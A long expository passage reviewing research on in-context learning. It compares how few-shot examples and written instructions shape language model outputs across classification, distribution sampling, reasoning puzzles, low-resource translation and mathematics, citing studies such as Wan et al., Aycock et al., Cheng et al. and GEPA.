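Besides label counts, models also pick up the format of answers from examples. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of examples on instruction-tuned models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 by sorting answers into three groups: those outside the allowed set ("neutral" on a task with only positive and negative), those in the set but worded in a way the scoring program didn't recognise, and those in the expected form. With five random examples, nearly all the answers took the expected form, which accounted for much of the gain in accuracy. The models improved little at choosing among valid labels, and on every classification dataset at least one model got worse at it. A detailed instruction that listed the permitted labels did about as well as the examples.

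When Long and colleagues replaced the random examples with the ones most similar to the new input, the models chose labels considerably more accurately. Their answers closely matched the labels of those examples, and the most common label was often the right one. Copying the most common label works well when similar inputs usually have the same answer. But when all the retrieved examples had the same label, they did less to keep the models' answers within the set of labels and the expected format.

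Long and colleagues found that models writing short stories and summaries also imitated the style of the demonstrations without being told to. The same reasoning applies to length, layout and vocabulary. Suppose the sender passes on three good replies to customers, each about forty words long, that open with an apology and promise a refund "within five working days". The receiver might then apologise to a customer who only asked about menu languages, or answer five questions in forty words. The worst outcome would be promising five working days to someone whose refund takes three weeks.

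Zhao and colleagues measured this sort of borrowing on facts. The 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 had to finish sentences such as "Obama was born in" after seeing four completed ones. It repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time, so at least a quarter of its answers were wrong copies. It overused the last two answers by 14 to 16 percentage points and the first two by about 8. A current model that can complete such sentences correctly should borrow far less. The risk probably remains highest for details that the receiver can't have learned in training, such as a company's refund period, because the example supplies the only figure in the prompt.

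### When the proportions are the task

For some tasks, the spread of answers is what the user wants. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) lists simulating people's behaviour, producing varied content, and games in which the best strategy is to mix moves in fixed proportions. No single answer is wrong in such a task. The test is how closely the frequencies over many answers match a target, and the usual measure is the total variation distance,

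TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when two distributions have no answers in common. A model that should choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, but always chooses A, scores ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

The sender can state a target probability or show it through examples. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods using coin flips. When the prompt stated how often a coin lands on heads, the figure had little effect on base models, which mostly gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Example flips had more effect. Three flips brought the models' probabilities noticeably closer to the target, but a gap remained even after a hundred, and larger models did no better.

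*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well five models could reproduce the survey answers of groups such as Democrats or women. When the prompt only named the group, the models produced stereotypes. For example, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, against 12% for real ones. Adding five similar questions with the group's real percentages narrowed such gaps considerably and improved the match for every model except GPT-3.5. Each of these examples gave the distribution of a whole group's answers, so a sender that copied out five people's individual answers would convey much less.

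The most discouraging result for both methods comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave GPT-4o target proportions for five simple choices and asked for one answer at a time, 200 times.

| Prompt to GPT-4o | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The stated proportions | 0.52 |
| The same, with 20 examples in those proportions | 0.50 |
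| The same, with a warning about the bias | 0.52 |
| The same, with steps for simulating a random draw | 0.43 |
| A request for a list of 20 answers at once | 0.03 |
| A request for the probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

GPT-4o did use the target percentages. When Jang and colleagues changed the target from 70% A to 70% B, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. It also followed "always output 5" perfectly, which is consistent with the success of instruction-tuned models with coins that always land the same way.

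The conflict with the coin study may come from the form of the task. Gupta and colleagues gave the model one running sequence to continue and read the probabilities directly, while GPT-4o had to answer a request with one choice. Later training seems to push models towards a single best answer. In three families of open models, the instruction-tuned version was further from the target than its base version (0.54 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, for example). Jang and colleagues suggest this happens because rewarding single answers makes it optimal to repeat the best one.

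The 0.03 in the last two rows comes from an easy test, because the proportions were already in the prompt and the model could nearly copy them. Real opinion surveys are a fairer test, since the model has to supply the figures itself. On those surveys, asking once for the percentages gave an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for simulating a hundred respondents. So if a task allows it, the receiver can write down the distribution and an ordinary program can do the random drawing.

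Jang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt between calls made open-ended answers from four small models much more varied, while changing spacing and punctuation did almost nothing. For simulated survey respondents, shuffling the options and rephrasing the question cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, so the sensitivity to order that harms a classifier was useful here.

### How much of this persists in newer models

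Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5, and two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model. For each task they used ten sets of examples and ten orders. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. The two models trained on DeepSeek's outputs varied most with order, by 3.6 and 2.9 points, and GPT-5 nano varied by 2.3. A reasoning model's answers can differ between identical runs, and this measure doesn't separate that noise from the effect of order.

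Most of these spreads are far smaller than those of GPT-3's smaller versions in 2021, but they're large enough to decide a close comparison between two prompts. Li and colleagues recorded only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models favoured frequent or recent labels. They could find a near-best order by trying 64 to 128 orders on a few hundred labelled questions, but the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another.

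A model can also have an internal bias that doesn't affect its average accuracy because other parts of the model cancel it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies open models such as OLMo-2, reports that reordering twelve demonstrations leaves the average result unchanged. The attention that reads the demonstrations gives more weight to late ones, but 24 other components offset this. With those components switched off, the models were biased towards whichever label came last.

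Instructions have often failed to correct these biases. Warning GPT-4o about its bias had no effect on average. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites an experiment by Youn and colleagues in which prompting and formatting did not reliably stop order from affecting a model's output, and only a change to how the network represents position did. Newer models from other families have the same trouble with randomness. Jang and colleagues asked five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a random number from 1 to 100, and each repeatedly favoured one number.

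None of this directly tests the instruction a sender would most naturally add, such as "ignore how often each label appears". A large reasoning model might well follow it, since reasoning also helped the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested use a precise description.

### House style and unwanted habits

This copying helps a company that wants its replies to sound alike. Three good replies show the greeting, tone, length and layout together, which a written style guide might need a page to describe. Copying also helps when a program has to read the receiver's answers, because a few examples that all end in a bare "Billing" or "Support" make the next answer likely to end that way too.

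Copying becomes a fault when the receiver copies something that belonged only to the examples, like the apology, the refund period or the run of "yes" answers. A sender can look for these features by listing what its examples have in common and checking whether each one should also appear in the reply to a very different message. Those that shouldn't appear there need to vary across the examples. If one reply runs to fifteen words and another to a hundred, the receiver is less likely to settle on forty. If the refund periods differ and each example shows the policy line the figure came from, the receiver is more likely to look for the right policy than to copy the nearest number.

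## When do examples beat written instructions?

A fair comparison of examples and instructions improves both with the same budget, since comparing a good version of one with a poor version of the other proves little. Wan and colleagues at Google ran such a comparison in 2024. They started with a prompt that held only the question and the cue "Let's think step by step", then used a fixed budget to improve either the instruction or the examples. They tested the results on 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic, arithmetic and language puzzles that earlier models found difficult. On average, improving the examples gave better results than improving the instruction.

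### Equal budgets

For each task, the researchers used a fifth of the questions, usually fifty, for practice and the other two hundred or so for the final test. One pass means running one candidate prompt on all the practice questions. Each method got 32 passes, or about 1,600 answers per task.

The best of the four instruction methods was ProTeGi, which works in rounds. The model under test answers the practice questions with the current instruction. A second, stronger model then reads the mistakes, criticizes the instruction and revises it to address the criticism. It also paraphrases earlier instructions, so each round produces four revisions and four paraphrases. The model under test tries all eight on the practice questions, and the most promising go into the next round. The budget allows four rounds.

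The demonstration methods need no second model. Whenever the model under test gets a practice question right, its answer, with the reasoning, goes into a pool of possible demonstrations. The search then looks for the set of three that helps most:

E* = argmax_E (1/n) Σ g(f(I, E, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here I is the instruction, E is a set of three demonstrations from the pool, and f gives the model's answer to practice question xᵢ. The function g is 1 if that answer matches the correct answer yᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of practice questions. E* is the set with the highest practice score. Trying every set would take too much computation, because a model that gets 30 of 50 practice questions right has 4,060 possible sets of three. Random search draws 32 sets and keeps the best. The mutation method draws eight sets, then repeatedly takes the best and makes eight variants of it by swapping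 one demonstration for another from the pool, until it runs out of passes.

The following table gives average test accuracy for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

| Demonstrations | Original cue | ProTeGi's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 68.1% |
| Three random ones from the pool | 66.9% | 70.8% |
| Three found by mutation | 72.9% | 77.3% |

The best demonstrations alone beat the best instruction alone by 4.8 points on average and scored higher on 22 of the 26 tasks. With half the budget, mutation still reached 71.5%. Choosing the demonstrations mattered a lot, though, as three random ones with the original cue scored slightly lower than the optimised instruction.

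The search that reached 77.3% in the last row used twice as many passes as the others, 32 for the instruction and another 32 for the demonstrations. When Wan and colleagues used only 32 passes in total, eight for the instruction and 24 for the demonstrations, PaLM 2 scored 76.4%, which was still higher than when all 32 went to either one alone.

Demonstrations also needed less data. With five or ten practice questions, ProTeGi's instructions did no better than the original cue, while demonstration search lost the least accuracy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects with few practice questions each, instruction search raised practice scores about as much as demonstration search did, but its gain did not carry over to the test.

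Luck probably explains part of this. Even when measured on fifty questions, a prompt's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so a search over 32 candidates will often pick one that got lucky. A lucky set of demonstrations still contains three correct solutions, and even random demonstrations raised PaLM 2's score by more than 6 points. But an instruction rewritten to fix a few particular mistakes may help only with those mistakes.

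### What the winning examples showed

The largest gains came on tasks where PaLM 2 could do each step but approached the whole task badly. In the web_of_lies task, the model is told whether the first person in a chain tells the truth, and each later person says that the one before lies or tells the truth. The model has to decide whether the last person tells the truth. PaLM 2 got 55% with the original cue, barely better than guessing, and 97% with the winning demonstrations. One of them goes through the chain in a fixed pattern, which PaLM 2 copied at each link: "Antwan says Maybelle tells the truth. So Antwan tells the truth."

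ProTeGi's instruction for the same task reached 82%. It described checking each person in turn and stopping at the first liar. This is bad advice because someone later in the chain may truthfully call that person a liar. In one answer that Wan and colleagues print, PaLM 2 did not follow the stopping rule, judged the first four people correctly and then got the last one wrong.

In a second task, seven people make a series of swaps, and the model must say what one of them holds at the end. The best instruction was to track the information over time and pay attention to each swap, and with it PaLM 2 scored 52%. The best demonstrations showed what both people had before and after every swap, and with them the score rose from 38% to 86%.

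But that result depended partly on an instruction. The 86% came from demonstrations that PaLM 2 had produced under a different cue, "Let's follow a step-by-step process", which another instruction method had found. Under the original cue, the same mutation search reached only 43%, so this was one of the four tasks on which the best instruction beat the best demonstrations. The pool contains only what the model writes under the current instruction, so if that instruction never leads the model to record both sides of a swap, no search through the pool will find a demonstration that does.

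On the snarks task, which asks which of two statements is sarcastic, the demonstrations the search selected gave answers without reasoning. The prompt still contained the cue "We should move forward in stages", but PaLM 2 followed the demonstrations and answered directly, and its score rose from 73% to 87%. Earlier work had found that writing out the reasoning doesn't help on this task, but the search selected demonstrations only by their scores, without using that finding.

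Some of the best instructions contained examples. For a task about the order of adjectives, ProTeGi found an instruction that scored 84.5%, compared with 55.5% for the original cue. It listed the usual order (opinion, then size, and so on), added a mnemonic, and then worked through four practice questions that the stronger model had pasted in, along with PaLM 2's wrong answers. When Wan and colleagues tested the parts separately, the prompt scored 71.0% without the four questions and 80.5% with only the four questions. The written rule helped, but the examples helped more. Since such pasted examples were common in the best instructions, the 68.1% average for instructions alone probably overstates how well instructions work without examples.

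### The same contest on other models

The researchers repeated the comparison on three more models. The table shows the best score that any of their methods reached in each column.

| Model | Original cue | Best instruction | Best demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 60.3% | 68.1% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.1% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.1% | 80.4% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
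| GPT-3.5 (11 tasks) | 59.0% | 68.9% | 76.8% | 80.2% |

Demonstrations did better every time, but the margin was smallest, at about 3 points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the strongest of the four models. With the original cue alone, it scored 93% on web_of_lies and 91.5% on the seven swaps. It already worked through these puzzles in a sensible way, so the demonstrations that had helped PaLM 2 so much improved its results only a little.

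Its largest gains came on other tasks. Random search raised its score from 33.5% to 65% on a task about whom a pronoun refers to, and from 52.5% to 82% on naming the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. In the pronoun task the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous", and sensible readers can disagree about when a sentence is ambiguous. Demonstrations show which sentences the test's writers considered ambiguous. This is only one possible explanation for the pattern, because the model also gained 21.5 points on sorting words alphabetically, where nobody disagrees about the answer.

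Demonstrations hurt performance on one task, recommending a film similar to those in a given list. Three demonstrations chosen by random search lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 56.5% to 45.5%, while ProTeGi's instruction raised it to 68.5%.

All four models date from before mid-2024, and their makers have since replaced them. None is a reasoning model, so the results don't show whether reasoning models still benefit from seeing steps laid out. The trend from PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.5 Flash suggests that this benefit shrinks in newer models.

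### More examples or better ones

On these puzzles, a sender with many correct answers would do better to choose a few well than to pass on all of them. With random demonstrations and the original cue, PaLM 2 scored 62.4% with one, 66.9% with three, 67.8% with ten and 66.9% with twenty. Gemini 1.0 Pro also peaked at ten. For both models, three chosen demonstrations beat every tested number of random ones by at least 3.8 points.

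Gemini 1.5 Flash can take far more text in its prompt, so Wan and colleagues gave it every practice question it had answered correctly, about 38 per task on average. It scored 80.4%, slightly better than with three random examples (80.0%) but worse than with the best three (83.3%). Results varied widely by task. On web_of_lies, the full set cut the score from 93% to 52%, and ProTeGi's instruction raised it to 98.5%. On film recommendation, the full set together with ProTeGi's instruction scored 85%, the highest of any combination.

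These numbers are small by the standards of many-shot learning, which fills the prompt with hundreds of demonstrations or more. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) named the approach, and it too used solutions the model had written itself. A plateau at ten random examples doesn't show what several hundred would do. The plateau also comes from tasks where the tenth example mostly repeats what the first three showed. The number of examples should matter more in tasks where each one adds something new, such as translation into an unfamiliar language.

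### A language from one book

The Kalamang language has virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long documents for language models, so a model can't have learned much of it in training. Tanzer and colleagues (2024) used it for the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English with a linguist's grammar in its prompt. Models that could fit the book in their prompts had some success. This looked like strong support for written instruction, since a grammar is about as thorough a description of a task as anyone could write.

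But a grammar also contains examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the Kalamang book into its translated sentences and word pairs, which make up about 18% of the text, and its explanations, which make up the rest. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part alone and both together, and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with CHRF++, which is higher when a translation shares more characters and words with a human one.

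| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five sentence pairs for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

When Gemini translated into English, it did slightly better with the examples alone than with the examples and explanations together. When it translated into Kalamang, the whole book led the examples by 3.6 points. That lead shrank to 0.7 once the researchers laid the examples out tidily and gave each one a gloss, a line that labels the parts of every word. One gloss, for instance, labels "sor=at" as "fish" plus a marker showing that the fish is the object. Glosses contain some grammatical description, so this version isn't purely a set of examples,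 but it takes up less than a quarter of the space the whole book does.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a sender. For each word in the sentence to translate, a program looked up five sentence pairs with a similar word. The resulting prompt was on average less than a hundredth as long as the book. It scored 4.5 points higher than the book for translation into Kalamang and one point lower for translation into English.

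Vocabulary explains most of this. Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose linearly with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, and that the explanations added nothing significant beyond the words they contained. A model can't deduce the Kalamang word for "dog" from a rule, and a translator needs hundreds of such facts. So the number of examples mattered here, though it had not on the puzzles. Adding 400 sentence pairs to those from the book raised Gemini's score from 26.6 to 33.4 into Kalamang and from 33.1 to 38.5 into English. A small translation model that the researchers fine-tuned on only the book's pairs did almost as well into Kalamang (34.2) as Gemini did with the entire book.

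The grammar book sometimes lowered Gemini's scores on languages it could already partly translate. When Gemini translated into Guarani, a language of Paraguay, the whole book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the book's examples alone left it nearly unchanged at 25.8.

Description did help a little on tasks closer to what a grammar describes. Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a list of standard facts about the language, such as its word order, and added it to the examples. Gemini then got up to 3 points better at telling a genuine Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one. Its accuracy at labelling the parts of words rose from 45.4% to 46.1%, which could easily be chance on 97 test sentences.

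The main result is solid for the two models tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but it may not hold for other models or other kinds of explanation. Linguists write grammars like this one for other linguists, not for learners. Using an explanation also requires finding the rule, recognising that it applies and carrying it out, and reasoning models are better at such sequences of steps than either of these two. Later papers still use the benchmark, but usually for other purposes. *SIEVE* (2026), which is about training models from written text, supplies roughly 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) of grammar tables and word lists together with about 375 sentence pairs, so its results can't show which part helped.

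### Examples that single out the rule

Besides supplying facts, as the Kalamang sentences do, examples can help by ruling out rules. Tong and colleagues tested the difference on Qwen3 models from 2025, the newest models in this comparison. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit two rules equally well, since each city is both the capital and the largest city. A model asked about the United States can't tell from them whether to answer Washington or New York. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only the largest-city rule.

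Their two tasks paired countries with sports and companies with people. For each task they prepared ten ambiguous examples and ten identifying ones, and drew between two and eight for every prompt. The smaller model, with 30 billion weights, improved more steadily with extra identifying examples than the larger one did. With eight examples, it scored 56% on sports using identifying examples and 16% using ambiguous ones. On people, it scored 99% and 82%. With only two examples, the gap on sports was much smaller, at 18% against 12%.

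Tong and colleagues controlled exactly how many examples in their arithmetic puzzle distinguished between the three possible rules. When all of them did, 16 examples brought the small networks' error below 5%. When half did, it took 32, and when a quarter did, it took 64. The networks needed about 16 informative examples each time, and the others didn't help.

These tests don't show that examples beat instructions, because no prompt spelled out the rule. "Name the largest city" would settle the question about the United States in four words. The tests show what an example has to do when it is the only source of the rule, and how easily someone could underrate examples by choosing ambiguous ones, such as Tokyo and Paris, which a sender looking for two typical cases may well pick.

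### What the favourable tasks have in common

On the evidence so far, examples work best when a task depends on many separate facts that no short description could cover. The Kalamang vocabulary is the clearest case. Another is the company that sorts its customers between "Desk 4" and "Desk 7" by habit rather than principle, since a full description of the scheme would amount to a list of its cases. For such a task, a sender should include as many examples as it can or, better, have a program fetch the ones closest to each new message. Examples should keep this advantage as models improve, because even a receiver that reasons well can't work out a word or a private habit it has never seen.

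Examples also work well when the sender can recognise a good answer but can't say what makes it good. Random search needs only a set of questions with known answers, and nobody has to understand why the chosen examples work best. An experienced instance with two hundred corrected messages in its prompt could hold back fifty of them, draw sets of three from the rest, and keep the set with which a fresh instance makes the fewest mistakes on those fifty. This takes about 1,600 very short answers, and the sender has to run the receiver before settling on a message. The three examples still won't show the receiver how to answer a customer who asks for a free month unless one of them covers that request.

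Readers in 2024 were most impressed that examples could show a model how to set out its working. That advantage is also the most likely to have faded, because it depended on a receiver that could do the steps but did not organise them. When the receiver organises the steps itself, a demonstration may add nothing or, as on the film task, hinder it. Wan and colleagues also tested only questions with short, checkable answers, leaving out long-form writing, where a program can't easily count mistakes.

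## When do written instructions beat examples?

Recent models have had so much practice at school mathematics that it is a natural place to check whether worked examples still help them. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on open models and found that a one-line instruction usually matched or beat eight worked solutions.

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion, and a few others, all instruction-tuned. The problems came from GSM8K, whose 1,319 test questions take three or four simple steps each, and from MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

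### A fault in the scoring

Zero-shot prompts looked weak at first because popular evaluation programs for GSM8K take the last number in a model's output as its answer, and a model may go on writing after it has boxed the answer. For example, if it boxes 39 and then adds that 39 of the 74 chocolates are left, the program takes 74 as the answer and marks a correct solution wrong. Demonstrations hide this fault because each ends with a sentence like "So the answer is 39", and a model that copies this ending puts its answer last.

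When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring program to read the number in the box, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K rose above every few-shot score. The comparison was uneven because the few-shot scores still came from the old program. They then applied the corrected scoring throughout and gave each model eight demonstrations, testing seven ways of picking them. Most few-shot scores were level with the zero-shot scores or below them, and changing the number of demonstrations helped little. The occasional gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, or roughly three problems, and on MATH nearly every few-shot prompt did worse than the prompt without examples.

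Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, Llama 2 with 7 billion and the first Qwen model with 7 billion did improve significantly with demonstrations. Since the scoring was now fair, the improvement must have come from better reasoning. Qwen2.5 with only 1.5 billion weights did best without demonstrations, so training seems to matter more than size here. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that they no longer need one in the prompt.

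### Demonstrations replaced with "XXX"

Cheng and colleagues also replaced text in the demonstrations with "XXX" in two tests that measure different things. In one, which used the old scoring, they blanked out the questions, then the questions and the reasoning, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage and ended at the zero-shot level. Because the old program only recognised answers in the right place, this test measures how well the demonstrations taught the format, and the closing phrase alone taught a good part of it.

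The other test measured whether the reasoning in the demonstrations helped three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights. The researchers replaced half of the text with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most settings accuracy hardly changed. The largest model sometimes did slightly better with half of the text missing than with the full solutions.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, but their error counts suggest a weaker conclusion. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but it missed only 91 problems both times. Adding the demonstrations therefore corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91. A stable average can hide many changed answers, though these changes don't prove that the model used the demonstrated solutions, because any small change to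 a prompt can alter a long calculation.

### Worked solutions that make reasoning models worse

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect in *DeepSeek-R1*. They write that few-shot prompting of their reasoning model "consistently degrades its performance", so they recommend that users describe the problem, specify the output format and leave out examples. They give no figures for the effect.

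Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured the effect on smaller open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The tests were AIME 2025, thirty hard problems from an American school math competition, and GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. For each question, a program searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put them in the prompt with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning.

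Every model was less accurate with demonstrations. One demonstration cut accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three cut it by as much as 35. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. Even the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost accuracy, though the style of the demonstrations was familiar from that training.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One is semantic misleading, where the model treats a similar-looking question as the same question and copies steps that don't apply. For example, one demonstration ranked compounds by reaction speed, using a rule about how crowded the reacting atom is. The new question also asked for a ranking of compounds, but these were benzene rings with different groups attached, and the model applied the crowding rule anyway.

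In strategy transfer failure, the model fails to use a method it should have copied. One demonstration found how far an unstable particle travels before it decays by calculating the particle's lifetime at rest, multiplying by a factor γ because fast-moving particles last longer, and then multiplying by the speed. The new question needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second, so its distance was too short by a factor of γ.

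These are selected cases, with no count of how often each failure occurs, and one of the main ones is weaker evidence than it appears. The problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. After a demonstration that split the same digits into two groups, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This rule is correct, although Wang and colleagues call it misapplied. The two sums total 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11, and with these digits the only possible difference is 0. If the model made a mistake, it probably left out the requirement that the last digit be even.

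The length of the solutions may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. They averaged about 6,100 tokens for AIME and 3,000 for GPQA, so three of them put about 18,000 tokens before an AIME question. Accuracy fell more on AIME than on GPQA, as one would expect if length mattered, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

### From a solution to written advice

A reasoning model's output has two parts, the reasoning z and the final answer y. With a question x and demonstrations D in the prompt, the probability of both is

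p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Demonstrations can do harm while the model reasons or while it writes its answer. Wang and colleagues first let the model reason with a demonstration in view, then deleted the demonstration before the model wrote its answer. Accuracy rose but stayed below the level without demonstrations, which means much of the harm must already occur during the reasoning.

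Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the worked solution out of the reasoning as well, and replaces it with written advice:

1. The model compares the demonstration's question with the new one and lists what they share and where they differ, without solving anything.
2. It reads the worked solution alongside this comparison and writes down the techniques that should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with the advice, but without the worked solution.

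An extended version adds up to three rounds in which the model proposes a correction to its own reasoning, checks it and revises. The table compares both versions with three methods that use no demonstrations. In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. In voting, it answers 32 times and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

| Test and model | Direct answer | Self-refinement | Insight-to-Solve | Extended version | Vote of 32 |
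|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-trained Qwen 7B | 42.0% | 45.3% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| AIME, R1-trained Qwen 14B | 50.0% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% | 34.7% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| GPQA, R1-trained Qwen 7B | 51.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| GPQA, R1-trained Qwen 14B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
| GPQA, Qwen3 1.7B | 39.0% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 42.4% | 41.9% |

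A full demonstration lowered these models' AIME scores by at least about 6 points, while advice drawn from a demonstration raised them by 4 to 6. But part of the gain over direct answering comes from extra computation. Self-refinement beat the basic version in four of the six rows, and voting beat the extended version in all three AIME rows. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained the most on AIME, going from 34% to 48%.

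The method also lets the model see the new question when it writes the advice, an advantage most senders lack. A sender that writes one message for two hundred future customers has to predict which techniques they will need.

### Why mathematics flatters the short prompt

Almost all of these results come from questions that the receiver already knew how to approach. A school mathematics problem contains its own instruction, such as a final question about how many chocolates are left. The examples added little beyond a format, which one line could specify. Cheng and colleagues' zero-shot prompt described no method, so they weren't really comparing written instructions with examples. The prompt's success means that strong models needed neither a description nor a demonstration.

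Examples helped even DeepSeek-R1 on a different kind of task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) tested it on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Its accuracy was 76.8% with no examples, 81.1% with five, 91.3% with thirty and 82.6% with fifty. The peak at thirty is probably partly luck, because the test had only about 550 reviews and each number of examples used a single random selection. Still, every number of examples tested gave higher accuracy than none. GPT-4o also improved, from 71.3% with no examples to 86.6% with forty, though five or ten didn't help it.

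The annotators' line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive" is partly their own convention, like the choice between "Desk 4" and "Desk 7". Each example held only a review and its label, so the model had no long solution to copy. The advice to avoid examples with DeepSeek-R1 is therefore too broad if it covers every task. But the experiment doesn't show whether examples were the best way to convey the line, because Huang and Wang's prompt named the five levels without defining them. A good definition might have closed some of the gap.

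### Instructions that a model rewrites after failures

Stronger evidence for instructions comes from tasks where the prompt has a real method to convey. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a program that improves instructions by having a model study its mistakes. It starts from a bare prompt, such as one that names the input fields and the output field, and repeats these steps:

1. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of practice tasks and records the model's reasoning, its output, the score and written feedback, such as an error message or the requirement that an answer missed.
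2. A model reads this record, works out which part of the prompt led to the failures, and rewrites the instruction.
3. The program tries the new instruction on the same batch. If the score improves, the instruction joins a pool of candidates, and the program scores it on a separate set of tasks.
4. The program picks the next candidate to revise, favouring those that do best on many individual tasks.

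The last step keeps an instruction that solves a few problems no other candidate can solve, even if its average score is low. In a comparison on four tasks, this gave twice the gain of always revising the candidate with the best average score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, an optimiser that can search for instructions and demonstrations together. They also ran MIPROv2 without demonstrations. The receiver in this table is GPT-4.1 mini.

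| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, both | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following precise constraints) | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
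| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combination on every task. On average, this reverses what Wan and colleagues found in 2024. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to newer models, which are better at following instructions and criticising their own work. The two MIPROv2 columns show that demonstrations lowered the score on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA, where a rule about constraints, evidence or privacy can be put into words.

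On HotpotQA, MIPROv2 gained 20 points with demonstrations, while GEPA gained 31 with an instruction. The task requires the model to write a second search query after reading the result of the first. GEPA's instruction explains that the missing document often covers a broader subject than the one already found. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the second query should name the region. The instruction also includes a sample query about the Madeira archipelago, much like the instructions with pasted questions that Wan and colleagues found.

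The comparison tests more than instructions against examples, because GEPA also learns from written feedback on each failure, and some of its lead may come from that information. The table also has no results for GEPA's instructions with demonstrations added. The search takes many runs, between 1,800 and 7,100 per task with Qwen3 8B as the receiver, though most of them were used to score candidates.

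GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which leaves the receiver fewer tokens to read. Instructions that GEPA developed on the weaker Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 achieved when it optimised for GPT-4.1 mini directly.

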